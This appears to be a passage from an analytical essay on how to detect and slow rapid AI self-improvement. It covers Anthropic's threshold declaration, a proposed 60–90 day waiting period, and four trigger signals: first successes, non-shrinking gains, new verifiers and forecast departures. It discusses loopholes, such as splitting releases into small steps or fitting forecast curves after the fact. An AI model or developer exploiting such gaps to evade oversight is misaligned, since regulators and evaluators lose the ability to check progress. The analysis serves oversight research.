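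*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by GovAI, argues that being honest about these limits is better than making a commitment the company wouldn't keep. That seems right, but it means the threshold now mainly triggers reports and precautions, and GovAI notes that the reports still depend largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

### Why Anthropic declared its threshold met

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for faster progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because it applies if Anthropic will "observe or expect" a doubling.

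The filing doesn't fully explain the decision, but its wording suggests the main reason. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the document. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a large acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had happened to it before. According to the filing, much of the evidence also comes from lagging indicators. By the time test scores start rising faster, the research behind them is already finished, so a company that waits for proof will act too late.

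The observed evidence was also too close to the threshold to show whether Anthropic had crossed it. METR estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of about 1.3 to 3, which extends well to either side of the threshold of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, though it agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of that time was low. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks the observed speed-up had already crossed the threshold by early November.

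The day before the filing, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research as a whole.

Declaring the threshold met because a speed-up is expected gives everyone more time, but it makes the decision much harder to check. As Zinner points out, the filing doesn't identify any particular future models or give a size or date for the speed-up. Anthropic also redacted evidence from METR's assessment, including forecasts of how future models would score, so outsiders can't tell whether the declaration was justified.

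### A wait after every stronger model

A trigger that applies to every new frontier model doesn't have to detect a jump. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then outlined possible legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. After training a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

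This rule has the advantage of requiring testing before the risky use. The testing period starts when training ends, whether the gain was steep or gradual. Its proposed length also roughly matches the time a serious review takes. Sixty days is twice as long as Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers to comment, and METR's eleven weeks would fit within ninety days.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day delay hopelessly inadequate. He supposes for the sake of argument that six more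 generations of Claude would come between the start of rapid self-improvement and the most dangerous capabilities, in which case the delays would total only 84 days.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers continue to work with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, so they don't independently confirm each other.

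Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. He would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown with China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

The rule has two gaps that matter for loops in which models generate their own training data. First, Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, although Lifland's calculation generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. A company could release many slightly better models and never have to wait, unless the law compared each one with the last model that had completed a wait. Second, the wait starts only after training ends. If a loop works like AlphaGo Zero's, with each round's model producing the data for the next, thousands of rounds could pass within one training run before the rule applied.

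### First successes on tasks that used to fail

Anthropic's policy says it may make sense to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding consequences. One candidate is a model's first success on a kind of problem it had always failed.

In the Manufactoria experiment, this signal would have given a useful warning. The model must have produced occasional correct programs during the roughly 450 steps before the jump, since it had nothing else to learn from. On the harder puzzles it never produced any, so the signal would correctly have given no warning.

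An ordinary test would probably have missed these successes. At a success rate of 0.01%, a test with 128 attempts has about a 1% chance of finding one, and it would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance. Training produced 768 attempts per step, so the training logs would have contained about 30,000 attempts after 39 steps. A developer could search those logs with little effort.

The main objection is that a trigger set off by any first success would raise many false alarms. The Lean loop of Bailey and colleagues proved roughly 130 statements that ordinary training had left unproved, without any sudden breakthrough. A better trigger might require several successes on related tasks and a success rate that keeps rising afterwards.

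Only the developer sees the logs, but an evaluator working inside the company could check them. If the verifier is a proof checker or a test suite, the evaluator could rerun it on the saved solutions. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators whose access is similar to an employee's, so this kind of check is now plausible.

### Gains that stop shrinking

A trigger set to fire when a round's gain is at least as large as the last would have raised a false alarm in R-Zero. The threshold is a natural choice because feedback within the loop is then strong enough for runaway growth. Both the 4-billion and the 8-billion-parameter model gained more in the third round than in the second, but the smaller model's score fell in the fourth.

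Requiring gains larger than the test's margin of error for several rounds in a row would help, but this takes time. In the earlier illustration, a loop whose gains shrink by 5% a round and one whose gains grow by 5% are hard to tell apart after three rounds. After ten rounds they are 23 points apart, but by then the growing loop has gained 63 points.

Whether a gain looks sudden also depends on the scale. When a fixed verifier triples the odds of a right answer in every round, the gains in percentage points grow and then shrink. Measured as a ratio of odds or in Elo points, the gain is the same every round, which describes the loop better. AlphaZero's chess training would not have triggered an alarm on the Elo scale, since each doubling of training steps added fewer rating points than the one before.

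A developer can measure all this from saved copies of its model. Outsiders see only the releases, which come a few times a year and differ in much more than the number of training rounds. A long enough series of releases would reflect the company's research as a whole more than any one loop.

### A new verifier

The earliest of these signals is the arrival in a new field of an accurate verifier that takes few resources to run. Nearly all the self-improvement loops that Tan and colleagues counted depended on automatic tests or similar checks. Anyone using this signal before 2024 would have correctly predicted that language models would improve fastest at mathematics and programming.

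But a verifier doesn't predict when rapid gains will come, only where they are possible. Computers could score a game of Go in 1968, but no program beat a professional without a handicap until 2015. A good verifier also doesn't have to be new or exact. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, filtering a model's output began to help even when the verifier let through about half of the wrong answers. A trigger that went off for every such verifier would be useless as a reason to stop training.

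A new automatic verifier could still be a reason to watch a field more closely. A company that builds one for, say, the design of biology experiments could begin testing its models in that field more often. Anyone can examine a public verifier such as Lean, and can estimate how often a less exact one accepts right and wrong answers by giving it examples with known answers. Companies' private verifiers are harder to examine because outsiders may not know they exist.

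### Performance that departs from a forecast

Of the four signals, departure from a forecast comes closest to a usable trigger, because it allows steady gains and goes off only when they stop being predictable. In Go, a trigger set at five years ahead of the earlier trend would have gone off in October 2015, when AlphaGo Fan was about six years ahead. That was five months before the match against Lee Sedol and two years before AlphaGo Zero. But only DeepMind knew of the result at first, because it did not publish it until the following year.

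In a more recent case, OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling about seven times as fast in February 2026. Three months at the old rate would have lowered the loss by less than 0.006, compared with 0.039 at the new rate. If OpenAI was training new models in those months, it could have noticed the change by early summer, but the public didn't learn of it until late November.

This case also shows the main weakness, which is that a departure alone isn't enough to identify its cause. If gw is right that OpenAI was catching up after two years of failed attempts to scale, the alarm would have correctly detected the unusual pace, but AI improving itself would not have been the cause. Misidentifying the cause might be acceptable if the trigger starts an investigation, but not if it stops a training run.

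The forecast also depends on which curve the developer fits to the data. Cheng and colleagues found that early data often fit a straight line and an S-curve about equally well. A developer that could choose the curve after the run could make almost any result look expected, so it would have to set the curve, the test and the permitted error beforehand.

That makes the signal unusually easy to check. When training begins, the developer could give a sealed forecast to a regulator or an evaluator such as METR, which could later compare it with the result without learning how the developer trained the model. Anthropic could do the same with the expectations behind its November declaration. Outsiders would still have to trust the declaration at first, but within a year or so they could find out whether the forecast was accurate.
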